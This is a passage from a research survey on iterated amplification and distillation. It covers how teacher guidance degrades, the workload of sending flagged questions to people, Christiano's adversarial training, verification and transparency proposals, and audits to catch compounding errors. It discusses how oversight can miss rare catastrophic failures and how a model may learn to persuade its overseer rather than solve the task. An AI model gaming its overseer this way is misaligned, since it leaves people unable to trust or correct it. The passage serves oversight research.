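Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Meet Students Where They Are*, measured how much a teacher model's guidance can deteriorate when it continues a weaker model's work. Their teacher, Qwen3-4B, solved 61 per cent of competition problems from scratch, but 29 per cent when it continued from the first half of the weaker model's attempt and 22 per cent from the first nine tenths. The weaker model solved 12 per cent by itself, so the teacher's lead shrank from 48.5 percentage points to 9.9. The researchers didn't have the teacher continue its own unfinished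 answers, so some of the drop may come from the length of the text.

They then trained the teacher to finish the learner's attempts, rewarding it for correct final answers. Its accuracy when continuing from halfway through an attempt rose to 50 per cent, while its accuracy from scratch fell to 54 per cent. Learners trained by this teacher averaged 35.3 per cent, compared with 31.5 for learners trained by the original teacher and 32.0 for those whose teacher had received the same amount of ordinary training. A second round, using fresh attempts from the improved learner, added 1.3 points, though both models had also trained for longer by then. Each result comes from a single run on mathematics problems with known answers.

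The result suggests that overseers should practise on the latest model's faulty work before each round. This practice directly addresses the shift in what the overseer sees, but it is hardest to provide for the questions where iterated amplification would be most useful, because nobody knows the answers to them.

Teachers can also fail to penalize nonsense. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* that once a learner began to repeat itself, the teacher assigned high probability to further repetition, so training did little to discourage it. Comparing the two models on several likely next words, instead of only the one the learner had chosen, raised the average score on five mathematics tests from 36.4 to 41.7. Without this change, correcting for differences in how the two models encode text raised the score to 40.7, so unreliable guidance was only part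 of the problem.

### Sending unfamiliar questions to a person

Some methods detect where a teacher's guidance becomes unreliable and stop using it. *O²PD* (2026) concentrates training on the opening part of the learner's answer, using the overlap between the two models' most likely next words to estimate how far into the answer the teacher is reliable. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) trains on the whole answer if it is correct, and otherwise only up to the estimated point where the teacher's guidance begins to deteriorate. Both methods are automatic, and neither uses human input on the part it leaves out.

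In the hand-off scheme that daozaich describes, a person would answer the questions that the model flags. Suppose a round has a million questions, 1 per cent of them unfamiliar, and a detector flags 90 per cent of the unfamiliar ones and 5 per cent of the rest. People then receive 58,500 questions, most of them false alarms, and 1,000 unfamiliar questions get through. At 30 seconds each, the pace that Christiano assumed for writing questions, answering the flagged questions would take one person about three and a half months. The workload grows with the share of unfamiliar questions, which is also when the safeguard matters most. If a fifth of the questions are unfamiliar, people receive 220,000, more than a year's work for one person, and 20,000 unfamiliar questions get through.

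The model's own confidence is a weak signal of mistakes, and it became less reliable over the rounds of Sumit and colleagues' experiment. Disagreement between separately trained models is a better signal, as in Lee and colleagues' work on multiplication, but the models can still make the same mistake on a new kind of question.

A person may also be unable to answer the questions the detector flags. For example, someone who needed the model's help with a transit plan can't handle the whole plan without it. Flagging is more practical for small subquestions, and a person who can't answer one can still keep a doubtful label out of the training data. The hand-written overseer in Christiano and colleagues' experiments did something similar when it returned a question mark.

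### Guarding against the worst case

Most of these safeguards reduce average error, so a rare catastrophic answer could still get through. In 2018, Christiano proposed adversarial training, verification and transparency as ways to look for such failures before the model causes harm.

In adversarial training, a second model searches for inputs that make the first one fail badly, and these failures become training examples. Christiano worried that there would always be more failures to find. In his illustration, finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds, so the 20th takes 12 days and the 30th takes 34 years. To help the searcher, he suggested amplifying it, showing it the model's internal workings, or letting it change some of the internal computation directly. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that one missed failure is enough for a catastrophe, and that it would be very hard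 to justify believing the searcher had found them all.

By 2026, researchers were using related methods in training, such as Kenton and colleagues' critic. Their results concern average performance and do not bound the worst case.

Verification means proving that no input leads to a given kind of bad behaviour. Large networks are very hard to analyse, and someone also has to define the behaviour precisely. Christiano suggested using a slow, trusted model of the overseer to define it. Researchers would prove that the fast distilled model never does anything the slow one would classify as catastrophic. They could then amplify the verified model to obtain a trusted overseer for the next round. This would supply the inductive step that Armstrong found missing, but the first round would still need a separate guarantee.

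Shah thought that this could work in theory, but he expected a proof to consult the definition orders of magnitude more often than training does, because most verification methods consult it freely. Christiano replied that the extra work might be small if the property is easy to satisfy and the task itself is hard, and Shah agreed that it isn't always a clear obstacle. These proofs work for small networks and simple properties, such as a classifier giving the same answer when a picture changes slightly, but not yet for the general behaviour of large language models. Even with better automated proof, someone would still have to define what counts as catastrophic.

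Transparency means inspecting the model's internal workings for signs of danger. Shah expected it to add safety without guaranteeing it, because nobody could show that the tools reveal every failure in a form people understand. Christiano also saw a risk in training against the failures the tools find, since many rounds of this might remove the failures people can recognise and leave the others. He wrote that anyone less than very confident in their tools should treat even one such failure as a near miss and seriously rework the project. Researchers in 2026 can read only some of what large models compute, so inspection is more useful for detecting danger than for proving safety.

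### What to measure in every round

Measurements taken entirely inside the loop can look good while the model gets worse. In *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026), the learner's disagreement with its teacher fell during training, and so did its accuracy on new problems. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) describes how repetitive text from a learner can lead the teacher to predict more repetition, so the two agree almost perfectly on a worthless answer. To notice compounding early, a designer needs measurements that don't depend on agreement between the models.

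One safeguard is to have people audit a random sample of each round's labels, working slowly and with whatever sources they need. If the share of wrong labels rises from 1 to 2 per cent, a sample of 500 will contain about 5 wrong labels and then about 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 2,500 labels, the numbers are about 25 and 50, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. Auditing some rejected labels as well lets auditors estimate φ and ψ. Retesting the latest model on earlier questions helps to distinguish a real decline from harder questions.

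The designer needs to measure coverage separately because average accuracy can hide a gap in coverage, as it did in the task that Shin and colleagues ran longest. The designer can sort the overseer's subquestions into kinds and count how many examples of each reach the training data after filtering.

The designer can measure how far the inputs have shifted since the previous round by training a small classifier to tell the two rounds' questions apart. If the classifier does much better than guessing, people should read the questions it classifies most confidently. These may be a small group of very different questions, the kind of shift that Kumar and colleagues' models could not adapt to. The same test works for the subanswers that the overseer reads. Zhang and colleagues' recovery accuracy tests the overseer more directly, by measuring how often the overseer reaches the right answer from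 the latest model's unfinished work.

Finally, people who haven't seen the model's answers can label a sample of each round's questions, and the designer can compare their labels with the loop's. This can reveal an error that all the copies share, which auditors might miss if they relied on the model for help. It may be the most expensive measurement, and for the hardest questions people may be able to label only the subquestions. If the two sets of labels agree less often while the loop's own overseer accepts as many answers as before, the model may be getting better at persuading the overseer rather than at the task.
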